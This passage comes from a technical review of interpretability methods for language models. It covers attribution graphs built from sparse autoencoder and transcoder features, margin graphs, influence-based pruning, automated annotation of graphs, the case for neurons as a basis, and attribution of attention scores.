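Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) were the first to build such graphs from SAE features, in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. They trained SAEs with 32,768 features each on the attention outputs, the MLP outputs and the residual stream at every layer of Pythia-70M. The SAEs did not explain 1% to 15% of the variance, so the researchers represented the part of each vector that the SAE did not reconstruct as an error node.

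To get a gradient for each feature, they rewrite an activation inside the running model as

$$x = \sum_i f_i\, v_i + b + \epsilon ,$$

where $f_i$ is a feature's activation, $v_i$ its decoder vector and $\epsilon$ the error. If the program computes $\epsilon$ by subtracting the reconstruction from $x$, raising $f_i$ lowers $\epsilon$ by the same amount and every feature's gradient is zero. They therefore treat $\epsilon$ as a constant when they calculate the features' gradients. This would also stop gradients from reaching earlier layers, so they copy the gradient past the SAE to the original activation.

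The weight of an edge from an upstream node $u$ to a downstream node $d$ is a product of two derivatives and a change:

$$\nabla_d m\;\,\nabla_u d\;\,(u_{\text{patch}} - u_{\text{clean}}).$$

The edge weight estimates how much $u$ affects the output through $d$, whereas an entry of $W$ covers only the effect on the downstream feature. For edges between the residual streams of successive layers, the weight excludes effects that pass through attention and MLP nodes, because those nodes have their own edges.

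Marks and colleagues checked their estimates of nodes' effects against real interventions on 30 inputs. Attribution patching was generally accurate, but it underestimated effects in the first MLP and the early residual stream. Integrated gradients, with ten steps between the two prompts' activations, was much more accurate there, so they used it for their circuits.

Their main test was subject-verb agreement, using phrases such as "The athlete that the managers like", which the model should continue with "does" rather than "do". They replaced every node outside a circuit with its average value and measured how much of the model's preference for the right verb survived. A circuit of fewer than 100 nodes explained most of the behaviour, whereas a circuit of neurons needed about 1,500 to explain half of it. Removing just a few of the circuit's nodes destroyed the behaviour.

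The comparison with neurons favours the features. An error node is a whole vector that can carry far more information than one neuron, and removing the residual stream's error nodes severely damaged the model. Marks and colleagues also use "neuron" for any single coordinate of the vectors they study, including coordinates of the residual stream, which have no special meaning. This may partly explain why Arora and colleagues later found MLP neurons to be as sparse a basis as SAE features.

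The circuits read as plausible algorithms. In the 86-node circuit for agreement across a relative clause, features for the subject's number promote matching verbs. In a parallel route, features for the clause boundary carry the number to the end of the clause. More than 85% of the features also appear in the circuit for sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars". But the 86 nodes recovered only 21% of the model's preference.

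They also used circuits to repair a classifier trained to tell professors from nurses on data where gender perfectly predicted profession. A person read the features in its circuit and removed those that concerned gender. On balanced data, accuracy rose from 61.9% to 88.5% overall, and from 24.4% to 76.0% for the combination of gender and profession with the lowest accuracy. Retraining after the removal raised the two figures to 93.1% and 89.0%, close to those of a classifier trained on balanced data. This is good evidence that the method finds features that matter to the output, though the repair did not depend on the edges between them.

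### SAEs trained for sparse links

Standard SAE training makes few features active at a time, but nothing in it encourages few links between them. Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, trained one SAE on an MLP's inputs and another on its outputs, with a penalty on the links:

$$\mathcal{L} = \text{MSE}(x,\hat x) + \text{MSE}(y,\hat y) + \frac{\lambda}{k^2}\sum_{i,j}\lvert W_{ij}\rvert .$$

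Here $x$ and $y$ are the MLP's input and output, $\hat x$ and $\hat y$ are their reconstructions, $W$ is the graph for the MLP alone, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

With about 32,000 features on each side and 1,000 tokens in a batch, $W$ would have around a trillion entries. The SAEs use a TopK rule, which keeps the $k$ largest preactivations at each token and sets all other activations to zero. With $k = 32$, only $32 \times 32 = 1{,}024$ entries per token can be nonzero. A formula derived by hand gives those entries in three matrix multiplications. Training the pair of SAEs took 72 minutes, compared with 33 for a single ordinary SAE.

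At a moderate penalty, the pair had far fewer large links than ordinary SAEs, with slightly worse reconstruction and similar interpretability scores. The links were also much sparser in the trained model than in a copy with random weights, so the sparsity partly reflects something the model learned.

Farnik and colleagues then tested whether these derivatives predict large changes by subtracting 1 from upstream activations, whose median was 2.5. The derivative almost exactly predicted the size of the downstream change in 97.7% of cases. In a sample of 10,000 links, 88% were linear over the usual range of activations, 10% had a jump like JumpReLU's, and 2% had another shape.

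These figures do not show that a whole layer is nearly linear, because the Jacobian starts at the MLP's input, after the normalisation layer, and excludes attention. Every link in the sample also joined two features that were active on the prompt, so the test could not count features that the change activated. Most failures in the test were downstream features that switched off.

### Features that enter and leave

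Li studied what happens when a change alters the set of active features. A TopK rule keeps the $k$ features with the largest preactivations, so the $k$th largest preactivation is the cutoff. A feature's margin is how far its preactivation must move, with the others unchanged, for the feature to enter or leave the active set.

Suppose $k = 2$ and features P, Q and R have preactivations of 5, 3 and 2.9, so that P and Q are active. An upstream change moves the preactivations to 4.9, 2.8 and 3. R replaces Q as an active feature, so Q's activation falls from 3 to 0 and R's rises from 0 to 3, although no preactivation moved by more than 0.2.

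The usual attribution graph cannot show this exchange, because it includes only features that were active before the change. Write $p$ for the downstream preactivations, $z$ for the activations and $\delta$ for the change in $p$ that $W$ predicts. The usual prediction, which Li calls the standard graph, changes only the features that were already active:

$$z_j^{\text{new}} = \begin{cases} z_j + \delta_j & \text{if feature } j \text{ was active,} \\ 0 & \text{if it was not.} \end{cases}$$

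Li's alternative, the margin graph, adds the predicted change to every preactivation and applies the TopK rule again:

$$z^{\text{new}} = \text{TopK}(p + \delta).$$

In the example, the standard graph predicts changes of −0.1, −0.2 and 0 when the true changes are −0.1, −3 and 3.

On five public pairs of TopK SAEs, setting one upstream feature to zero changed the next SAE's active set in 74% to 89% of cases. In those cases, the features that entered or left the set accounted for an average of 73% to 84% of the squared change in activations. Reducing the upstream feature's activation by a tenth changed the active set in 19% to 25% of cases.

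The table gives the median size of the prediction error, divided by the size of the true change in activations. A perfect prediction scores 0, and predicting no change scores 1. Each cell shows the error for the standard graph first and the margin graph second.

| SAE pair | Feature reduced by a tenth | Feature halved | Feature set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, layers 3 and 4 | 0.017 → 0.010 | 0.702 → 0.042 | 0.739 → 0.121 |
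| Pythia-160M, layers 6 and 7 | 0.007 → 0.005 | 0.759 → 0.016 | 0.774 → 0.032 |
| Pythia-70M-deduped, layers 3 and 4, TopK | 0.018 → 0.010 | 0.781 → 0.039 | 0.794 → 0.128 |
| Pythia-70M-deduped, layers 3 and 4, ReLU | 0.003 → 0.002 | 0.027 → 0.011 | 0.075 → 0.022 |

The gain comes from recomputing the cutoff that determines which features are active, not merely from tracking more features. When Li kept every feature's predicted preactivation but compared it with the old cutoff, the error on the first pair, pooled over the three sizes of change, was 0.516. With a new cutoff, it was 0.033. On the TopK pairs, 80% to 90% of the features that the margin graph predicted would become active did so.

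Li proves that the margin graph is exact if the layer responds linearly along the change, so its remaining error must come from curvature in attention, the MLP or normalisation. Recomputing the attention weights, as Kramár and colleagues proposed, lowers the margin graph's error for a zeroed feature on the first pair from 0.121 to 0.072. The same correction lowers the error of the standard graph, which does not reselect the active features, only from 0.739 to 0.731. For single features in these TopK SAEs, a better derivative therefore helps little until the prediction also accounts for features that enter and leave the active set.

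Curvature matters more when several features change together. In the first pair, setting all 16 active features to zero gave the margin graph an error of 0.670, slightly worse than the standard graph's 0.631. Integrated gradients with a new selection had an error of 0.124 at five steps, but needed five derivatives for each set of features.

The margin graph also does not save time in practice. On a data-centre graphics processor, predicting the 48 changes tested at one position took 10.3 milliseconds with the graph, while rerunning the layer exactly took 2.9 milliseconds. Recomputing is therefore the faster option for someone who only wants the new activations.

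The ReLU pair behaves differently because a ReLU activation starts from zero when a feature switches on. Setting a feature to zero pushed some downstream feature across zero in 69% of cases, but those downstream features made up only 5% of the squared change. The ReLU and TopK SAEs were also trained differently, so the selection rule may not explain the whole gap. Still, the theory predicts a large difference, and this problem should have little effect on Marks and colleagues' circuits, which use ReLU SAEs.

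JumpReLU lies between the two rules. Features don't compete for places, but an activation jumps from zero to the threshold when a feature switches on. Ameisen and colleagues' cross-layer transcoders use JumpReLU, so a small change could cause similar jumps in their graphs. Li defined a margin for JumpReLU but did not measure any JumpReLU SAEs or transcoders.

### Better activations, worse predictions of the output

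Li tested whether predicting the SAE's activations more accurately also predicts the model's behaviour more accurately. The test used the Pythia-70M pair at layers 3 and 4 and 200 prompts such as "The author near the cabinets", where the verb should agree with "author". For each change to an upstream feature, Li wrote the predicted downstream activations into the model, ran the rest of the model, and compared the shift in its preference for the right verb with the true shift.

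| Activations written into the model | Mean error (logits) |
|---|---|
| Standard graph | 0.146 |
| Standard graph plus random new features | 0.185 |
| No change | 0.237 |
| Exact new activations | 0.269 |
| Margin graph | 0.285 |

The margin graph did worse than predicting no change. Even the exact activations predicted the shift poorly, so errors in predicting the activations cannot be the main cause. All these tests kept the SAE's reconstruction error at its old value. When Li updated the reconstruction error as well, the exact activations reproduced the true shift almost perfectly.

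The example with P, Q and R shows why the old reconstruction error does so much damage. Suppose the three features read and write along separate coordinates, so the stream is $(5, 3, 2.9)$. The SAE rebuilds $(5, 3, 0)$ and leaves $(0, 0, 2.9)$ as its error. After the change, the stream is $(4.9, 2.8, 3)$, the SAE rebuilds $(4.9, 0, 3)$, and the error is $(0, 2.8, 0)$. The stream has barely changed, but Q has moved from the reconstruction to the error, and R has moved from the error to the reconstruction.

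Adding the new activations to the old error gives $(4.9, 0, 5.9)$, which counts R twice and omits Q. Adding the standard graph's prediction to the old error gives $(4.9, 2.8, 2.9)$, which is almost exactly the true stream. The standard graph is wrong about which SAE features are active because it keeps the old set, but that set is consistent with the old error.

In the real SAEs, the decoded change from entering and leaving features was typically 1.25 to 1.72 times as large as the total change in the stream. The reconstruction error changed in the opposite direction and cancelled the excess. Much of what looks like one feature replacing another is therefore a change in how the SAE represents nearly the same vector. The output test covers only one task and one pair of SAEs, but the cancellation appeared in all five public TopK pairs.

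### Paths through two layers

The same omission affects longer paths. Li predicted how a change after layer 3 of Pythia-70M would affect SAE features after layer 5. One method predicted the activations of the SAE after layer 4, decoded them into a change in the residual stream, and passed that change through the next layer. Its error was 0.884 with the standard graph and 0.999 with the margin graph, hardly better than predicting no change. Replacing the predicted layer 4 activations with the exact ones still gave an error of 0.996.

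A single derivative through both layers, without converting the change into SAE features in between, had an error of only 0.053. Converting midway drops the change in the reconstruction error, which also affects the next layer. A chain of features can still be a readable summary of a path, but in these SAEs multiplying the links along it gives a poor estimate of the path's effect. Error nodes with incoming edges, which Marks and colleagues include in their graphs, can carry the missing part, but nobody can yet describe what such a node represents.

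### SAEs from different training runs

Two SAEs trained on the same activations from different random starting points learn partly different features. To see whether their graphs still agree, Li wrote each decoder and encoder vector from one run as a combination of up to 32 vectors from another. If the fit were perfect, there would be a matrix $N$ with $E_A = N E_B$ and a matrix $M$ with $D_A = D_B M$. Run A's graph would then follow exactly from run B's:

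$$W_A = N\,W_B\,M .$$

The layer's Jacobian is the same in both graphs, so only the features need translating. This translation reproduced 57% of the whole graph's squared size, compared with 22% when each feature could match only one other. For links between features active in run A, it reproduced 85%.

That share fell to 47% when run B's graph contained only the features active in run B. Most of the loss came from features just below the cutoff. Adding back the tenth of inactive features closest to the cutoff recovered 73% of the loss, while adding back a random tenth recovered 11%. Two published graphs of one prompt could therefore look quite different because different nearly tied features were active in their SAEs, even though the underlying links largely agree.

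### What SAEs gain and lose against transcoders

Links between SAE features pass through the model's own attention, MLP and normalisation layers. A transcoder can reproduce an MLP's output through a different computation, in which case its gradients describe the transcoder rather than the model. SAEs can also describe any activation vector, including attention outputs and the residual stream, whereas a transcoder describes only what an MLP does.

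The main drawback of linking features through an MLP is that the link holds for only one prompt. Dunefsky and colleagues give the example of a feature for Polish surnames that activates a later SAE feature on some input. The derivative on that input does not show whether English surnames would also activate the later feature, or whether Polish surnames always do. Averaging over many prompts gives a more general result but hides how important the connection is on any one prompt. The direct connection between two transcoder features, by contrast, has a fixed part that depends only on the weights, apart from the scaling by normalisation.

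An SAE link also doesn't show what happens inside the MLP, because it gives only the combined slope through all the neurons. Farnik and colleagues argue that transcoders and their own paired SAEs explain different things. A transcoder feature identifies a piece of computation in the MLP that concerns some concept, while the paired SAEs show which few input features an output feature depends on. They don't think the two methods can be meaningfully compared numerically without much better ways to evaluate explanations of MLPs.

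Dunefsky and colleagues compared transcoders with SAEs on three models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, and found transcoders at least as good at combining sparsity with fidelity to the model. In their blind comparison of features, 16 of the 38 interpretable SAE features seemed to respond to a single token regardless of context, compared with 6 of the 41 interpretable transcoder features.

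## How are single contributions assembled into a readable graph?

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges between features. Ameisen and colleagues make the graph readable by choosing which edges to compute, deleting the nodes and edges that matter least to the output, and grouping similar features by hand. Much of the later work follows their procedure, often using shared software.

### Building the full graph

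The program first runs the model on the prompt, records its activations and runs the transcoders on them. A feature becomes a separate node at each token position where it is active. The other nodes are the prompt's tokens, a few likely output tokens, and one error term for each layer and position.

Computing the edges takes one backward pass per target, so the computing time grows with the number of active features, many of which have little influence on the output. For longer prompts, Ameisen and colleagues therefore process the most influential nodes first. They start with the output tokens, which gives each feature's direct edge to the outputs. The features with the highest estimated influence become the next targets, and the program updates its estimates after each round until it has processed a set number of nodes. In *circuit-tracer*, the open-source library by Hanna and colleagues,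 the default limit is 7,500 features.

The estimate of a feature's influence can only rise during this process, because each new target can add routes to the output but never remove them. A feature that affects the output only through a long chain may come late in the order or be left out when the limit is reached.

### Influence

A feature's direct edge to the output leaves out what it contributes through other features. To include these indirect contributions, Ameisen and colleagues calculate an influence score for each node. They divide the absolute value of each edge by the sum of the absolute values of all edges into the same target, so that each target's inputs sum to one. The results form a matrix $A$ with a row for each target and a column for each source.

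The strength of a path is the product of the normalised edges along it. $A$ contains the paths of one step, $A^2$ those of two steps, and so on. Adding them all up gives

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I-A)^{-1} - I .$$

The series ends after finitely many terms because edges only run forwards through the model. A node's influence is its entry in the output's row of $B$. If the graph has several output tokens, the node's influence is the average of its entries in their rows, weighted by the tokens' probabilities.

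Take a graph with a prompt token T, a feature F and an output Y. T contributes 4 to F, which has no other input. T also contributes −3 directly to Y, and F contributes 3. The inputs to Y have absolute values of 3 and 3, so each becomes 0.5. With rows and columns in the order T, F, Y,

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = A + A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0.5 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

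In the last row, T has an influence of 1 and F has an influence of 0.5. A node's influence is the probability that a random walk backwards from Y passes through it. At each step, we choose one of the current node's inputs with probability equal to its normalised edge weight, and we stop when there are no more inputs. Here the walk always ends at T and passes through F half the time.

A node's influence measures how much of the calculation runs through it, whether or not the node changes the result. It doesn't measure causal effect, because the absolute values discard the signs. In the example, T has the highest possible influence, but its two routes contribute −3 and +3 to Y and cancel. Removing T would also switch off F, so Y would stay at zero.

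Normalising the inputs also cancels one of the frozen denominators. Every edge into a target contains the factor $1/\sigma_t$, where $\sigma_t$ is the denominator in front of the target's MLP, so dividing by the sum removes it. In the earlier example, the long vector C = (0, 0, 12) reduced A's edge from 0.6 to 0.23 and B's from 0.4 to 0.15. After normalisation, the edges are 0.6 and 0.4 with or without C. C has an edge of zero, so it gets no influence through this target. Pruning by influence could therefore delete the feature that weakened the target.

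### Pruning and two scores

Ameisen and colleagues prune the nodes first. They rank them by influence and, by default, keep the top nodes that together account for 80% of the total. They then recompute influence on the smaller graph and score each remaining edge by multiplying its normalised size by the influence of its target. They keep the highest-scoring edges, up to 98% of the total score. This typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 edges. They chose both thresholds by hand.

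The 80% is only roughly a share of what explains the output, because the total counts each path once for every node on it. But the ranking avoids a problem that Ge and colleagues had with signed scores, where a source could score higher than the only feature through which it acted. Here, a source's normalised share of any target is at most one, so its influence can't exceed that of the only feature it acts through. Using absolute values also keeps features that worked against an answer, whereas Ge and colleagues' method deletes them.

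Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much a graph depends on features rather than error nodes. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that starts at the prompt's tokens rather than at error nodes. The completeness score is the average share of a node's input that does not come from error nodes, weighted by each node's influence.

Suppose an error node supplies 1 of the 4 units that F receives, and T supplies the other 3. T's influence on Y is now $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.75 = 0.875$, which is the replacement score. In the completeness score, Y has a weight of 1 and receives no input from errors, while F has a weight of 0.5 and receives a quarter of its input from an error node. The completeness score is therefore $(1 + 0.5 \times 0.75)/1.5$, or about 0.92.

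Pruned nodes count as errors in both scores. The table shows the trade-off for one prompt, "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", which the 18-layer model continues with "SG".

| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

Both scores are computed from the graph alone, so they don't measure whether the features work the way the model does. A transcoder could score well even if it reproduced the MLPs' outputs through a different mechanism.

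### Grouping features

A pruned graph can still contain hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. Many nodes do nearly the same thing on the prompt, like the three features for "digital" in the acronym graph. Ameisen and colleagues combine such features into supernodes, the boxes in their simplified drawings. They group features that respond to similar contexts, promote similar tokens or have similar edges, depending on what they want to explain. They tried clustering features automatically by their decoder vectors or edges, but no method produced all the groupings they needed.

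The edge between two supernodes is a weighted average. For each target feature $t$ in group $T$, it adds up the shares of input $A'_{ts}$ from all the features $s$ in group $S$:

$$A_{S\to T} = \frac{\sum_{t\in T} f_t \sum_{s\in S} A'_{ts}}{\sum_{t\in T} f_t}.$$

The weight $f_t$ is the fraction of the target's input that comes from outside its own group. A feature that gets most of its input from another member of its group therefore has a small weight.

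Grouping features involves judgement. For the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the group for Michael Jordan includes a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy". Ameisen and colleagues kept it because its behaviour relevant to this prompt fits the group. They also left necessary but uninteresting features out of their drawings, such as one that marks a prompt as a maths problem. They deliberately did not measure how much of the output a drawing explains, and the completeness score applies only to the pruned graph behind the drawing.

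Annotating one graph in full can take a researcher an hour or two. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) used the language model GPT-5 mini instead. The model writes a short description of each feature, based on texts that activate it and tokens it promotes. It then sorts the 50 most influential features into named groups, assigns the rest in batches, and finally merges or drops groups. This costs about 5 cents for a graph of 40 to 80 features and 60 cents for one of about 585.

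Patel and colleagues compared the results with 15 human-annotated graphs of Gemma-2-2B. In one test, a language model read a description of a group and had to pick the one feature out of ten that belonged to it. In the other, it had to pick the five texts out of ten that activated features in the group.

| Who made the groups | Right feature chosen | Right texts chosen | Features grouped per graph |
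|---|---|---|---|
| People | 66.6% | 81.8% | 33.7 |
| GPT-5 mini, top 50 features | 80.8% | 81.7% | 26.9 |
| GPT-5 mini, all features | 93.4% | 83.2% | 207.5 |
| Random | 22.1% | 54.7% | – |

The first column probably overstates how good the automated groups are. GPT-5 mini sorted features by their descriptions, and the test used the same kind of descriptions, whereas people may also have grouped features by their edges. The nine wrong answers came from features left ungrouped in the same graph, so they are easier to rule out when an annotator has grouped nearly everything relevant and left few similar features behind. In the second column, the automated groups do about as well as the human ones.

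A more useful test is whether the groups contain a known step of reasoning. To complete "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", a model can first recall Texas and then its capital. For 97 of 100 such prompts, the automated annotation included a group for the intermediate state or country. Suppressing that group made the right answer less likely, and amplifying it made the right answer more likely.

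The approach did less well on arithmetic, where the labels were too coarse to show the known structure. It ignores the features' layers, their token positions and the edges between them, so it uses the graph mainly as a list of important features. This may be enough for a first search. Patel and colleagues annotated graphs for 1,000 Wikipedia sentences, had another model rate them, and reviewed the ten most promising by hand. Two were interesting. In one, river features were active on "the highway begins to follow the North", which mentions no water, before the model wrote "Fork" and then continued with "of the Flathead River".

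### Cross-layer or per-layer transcoders?

Ameisen and colleagues built graphs of their 18-layer model from cross-layer transcoders, from ordinary transcoders at each layer, and from neurons. The table compares the two kinds of transcoder, each with 10 million features. The path lengths come from one prompt, "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", and the scores from another, "Examiner interviews are available via".

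| | Cross-layer | Per-layer |
|---|---|---|
| Average path length from token to output | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| Completeness score | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Replacement score | 0.61 | 0.37 |

Completeness is nearly the same for both, so a typical important node gets about a fifth of its input from errors in either graph. The replacement scores differ because these losses compound along a path. If 80% of the input is explained at each of 2.3 steps, about 60% of the influence reaches back to the tokens, compared with about 40% if 78% is explained at each of 3.7 steps. This calculation is rough because the figures come from different prompts, but its results are close to both replacement scores. Much of the cross-layer advantage may come from having fewer steps. The score doesn't show whether a graph removes needless repetition or skips steps the model takes.

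Normalisation is one reason to expect redundant nodes in a per-layer graph. The residual stream grows with depth in this model too, and each normalisation layer shrinks information from earlier layers with everything else. Ameisen and colleagues suggest that the model must repeatedly amplify information to keep it readable. A per-layer graph needs a new node for each amplification, while a single cross-layer feature can represent them all.

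Other groups have confirmed the advantage on small open models. In 2025, Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath introduced a joint replication by researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind. On GPT-2, cross-layer transcoders generally did better than per-layer ones, even with the same number of parameters, though not dramatically. The researchers also found that it is best to train transcoders with five to ten times as many active features as the final graph should have, then prune the rest.

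Better imitation of the model's output does not guarantee a better graph. The same researchers fine-tuned a set of GPT-2 transcoders so that the model's predictions would change less when all the MLPs were replaced at once. The KL divergence from the original predictions fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score also fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705. Error nodes were still so prevalent in many of the graphs that the researchers could not trace the important circuits.

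### The case for neurons

Neurons need no extra training, and a graph that includes all of them has no reconstruction error. Ameisen and colleagues' comparison put neurons at a disadvantage. To make neurons about as interpretable as the features of their smallest transcoders, Ameisen and colleagues set every activation below a threshold to zero and counted what this removed as error. But Arora and colleagues found that a circuit of about 100 neurons was enough for subject-verb agreement, a task on which Marks and colleagues had needed about 1,500 neurons to explain half of the behaviour.

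In late 2026, researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire and in Anthropic's Fellows Program argued that single neurons are also easier to understand than most of the field had assumed. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October essay, Cammarata treated a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that roughly 90% of these halves have one main job and another 7% have two related jobs. The share depends on how weak an activation can be and still count.

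The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports firmer tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its MLP blocks, or experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. AI agents ran experiments to write a description of each neuron. Given a description, a judge model could distinguish passages where the neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. Most neurons had a single or clearly dominant role. Tigges and colleagues identified these roles from each neuron's connections to earlier and later neurons, so the approach already relies on small attribution graphs.

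They also found that strongly negative activations carry much of a neuron's influence. A threshold that keeps only large positive values would delete these activations. Deleting them may not have mattered in the 18-layer model, but it could matter in the many current models with gated MLPs, whose neurons can have large negative activations.

A neuron with several roles causes trouble in a graph of one prompt only if two of those roles occur at once. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at the same time in about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes "John" both on a prompt about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and on one about who wrote the fourth Gospel. An automated description of the inputs that activate this neuron does not mention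 John, although its output means the same thing in both cases.

Shone and Dunlap also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning when moved to most other layers, which should make it easier to group neurons across layers. However, they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. These neurons generally concerned related concepts, so a graph of such a fact might be readable only after the neurons are grouped.

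Size is the main obstacle. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit of a 2.9% rise in loss to 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons overall. In the Gemma 3 family, the number per token rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest. Goodfire's figure of 7.8% for Qwen3.6 also leaves out an expert that is always active. With that expert included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under the same rule.

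By comparison, the largest cross-layer transcoder for the 18-layer model had about 88 active features per token, and the one for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 235. The comparison is biased against neurons, because a 2.9% rise in loss is a far stricter standard than these transcoders meet. A graph also needs only the neurons that matter for one output, and Arora and colleagues' circuit suggests that there can be few of these. But that circuit is for subject-verb agreement, a narrow choice between two forms, so 100 neurons may not be typical. Patel and colleagues have run their annotation method on neurons for the 100 questions about capitals, so automated grouping is available for larger neuron graphs too.

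Gated MLPs also make a neuron's edges more complicated than a transcoder feature's. Even with attention and normalisation frozen, a gated neuron's input is not a plain sum, so a graph of such neurons needs an extra rule to divide the credit, such as the halving rule in RelP.

### Software and other kinds of model

*circuit-tracer* now works with ready-made transcoders for Gemma 2, Llama 3.2, Qwen 3, GPT-OSS and Gemma 3 models of up to 27 billion parameters. It builds and prunes the graph with the same default thresholds of 0.8 and 0.98, displays it in a browser, and lets the user change features and rerun the model. A free cloud GPU is enough for Gemma-2-2B.

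Users can run the library on the website Neuronpedia without installing anything, and they had generated more than 7,000 graphs there by the time of the joint replication. According to Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream*, the site also accepts graphs made by other programs from other models, if they follow its file format. Researchers can therefore inspect graphs from different methods in one interface.

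Most cross-layer transcoders take a lot of compute to train, because each feature needs a decoder vector for every later layer. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training takes about 210 hours on one H100 processor for a set with 2 million features on Gemma 2 2B, and about 3,844 hours for 5 million features on the 9B model. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) released a library that spreads the features over several processors, compresses the stored activations, and passes the finished transcoders to *circuit-tracer*. They trained a set with about a million features on Llama-3.2-1B in 17 hours on eight H100s, and compression cut the storage from about 20 terabytes to 4.

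Draye and colleagues report replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness scores of about 0.95 for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. Both scores are higher than in the 18-layer example, but the models and prompts differ, so the gap does not show that the transcoders are better. Training directly for a higher replacement score gave unstable results.

Researchers have also extended the graphs beyond text. In *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models*, the input to Gemma-3-4b-it includes 256 vectors that summarise an image. Unlike a word, such a vector has no obvious meaning, so the researchers made heat maps of the parts of the image that the vision encoder attends to, and human experts labelled and grouped the features. The researchers found that features combining visual appearance with meaning appear only in the later layers. Their case studies include a link between Mars and the space shuttle,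 and a hallucination about a hand with six fingers.

They pruned edges whose absolute size fell below a fixed cutoff, instead of ranking edges by influence. Every edge into a target is divided by the target's normalisation denominator, so when the residual stream has a large norm, these edges all shrink, and a fixed cutoff can delete some that supply a large share of the target's input.

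## What is lost when attention patterns are held fixed?

When attention patterns are frozen, an edge between two token positions shows what the heads copied but not why they attended where they did. In Elhage and colleagues' terms, a head's output-value circuit determines what it copies, and its query-key circuit determines where it attends.

Graphs that hold attention patterns fixed don't show how the model chooses where to attend. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) write in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* that this makes the graphs useless for many prompts, because that choice is the main step in the computation.

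### Two graphs without the deciding step

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". This is induction, in which a model repeats what followed an earlier occurrence of the current word. The original graph has a strong edge from the "Sally" features on the first "Sally" directly to the output. The edge is correct, but it doesn't explain why the model copied from that token.

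The second prompt asks when World War II ended and offers (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The model answers "B", and the graph has an edge from "B" features on the option's letter to the output "B". A model that always chose the second option could produce the same edge, because the edge does not depend on 1945 being the right year.

### Splitting an attention score into pairs of features

Before the softmax, a head's score for reading position $j$ from position $i$ is the dot product of a query and a key:

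$$S_{ij} = \frac{(W_Q N_i\, x_i)\cdot(W_K N_j\, x_j)}{\sqrt{d_h}} .$$

$W_Q$ and $W_K$ are the head's query and key matrices, $d_h$ is the length of the query and key vectors, and $N_i$ and $N_j$ are the frozen normalisation matrices at the two positions. The score is bilinear, meaning that it is linear in each stream vector when the other is fixed. If each vector is a sum of features, a bias and an error, the product therefore splits into pairs. With RMSNorm, feature $m$ at the query position and feature $n$ at the key position contribute

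$$S_{ij}^{m,n} = \frac{a_m\, a_n}{\sqrt{d_h}\;\sigma_i\,\sigma_j}\;\text{dec}_m^\top\,\Gamma\, W_Q^\top W_K\,\Gamma\,\text{dec}_n , \qquad \Gamma = \text{diag}(\gamma).$$

These terms, plus those that involve a bias or an error, add up to the attention score. Ge and colleagues split scores this way in 2024, and Kamath and colleagues call the method QK attribution. Many models use rotary position embeddings, which rotate queries and keys by an amount that depends on position. The split still works for any two positions in these models, but the weight between two features changes with the distance between the positions.

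Of the formula's two frozen denominators, the key's $\sigma_j$ scales only the score for position $j$, while the query's $\sigma_i$ scales every score from position $i$ and so makes attention sharper or more even. Suppose a head has scores of 4 and 0 for two positions, which gives the first 98% of its attention. If a feature at the query position doubles $\sigma_i$ without interacting with any key, the scores become 2 and 0 and the first position's share falls to 88%, even though all of the feature's pair terms are zero.

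Some models also normalise the queries and keys. The notes for TransformerLens, *A library for mechanistic interpretability of GPT-style language models*, list this step among the changes made to support OLMoE. A graph has to freeze these denominators as well. If there are no biases, the second normalisation cancels the scaling from the first. A long vector in the residual stream then affects the attention scores only if the query or key matrix maps it to a nonzero vector.

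The softmax is still nonlinear even with every denominator frozen, so the effect of a score contribution on attention depends on all the scores. If a pair supplies 2 of the 4 points in the example, removing it lowers the first position's share from 98% to 88%. If the other position also had a score of 4, removing the same pair would lower the share from 50% to 12%. A term that adds the same amount to every position's score does not change attention, however large it is. Kamath and colleagues note that explaining why a head attended to one token may require explaining why it did not attend to others. Their method gives the scores for all positions, including negative contributions, but a person still has to find the important ones.

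The number of feature pairs is another problem. With 100 active features per token, each head has 10,000 feature pairs for every pair of positions. A 100-token prompt has 5,050 pairs of positions that a head can use, so the 144 heads of GPT-2 Small would produce about 7 billion terms. Summing the terms for each query feature shortens the list, but positive and negative terms can then cancel.

### Finding the heads behind an edge

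A researcher needs to know which heads matter for an edge before examining their scores. This is difficult in a transcoder graph because each edge adds up a huge number of possible chains of heads.

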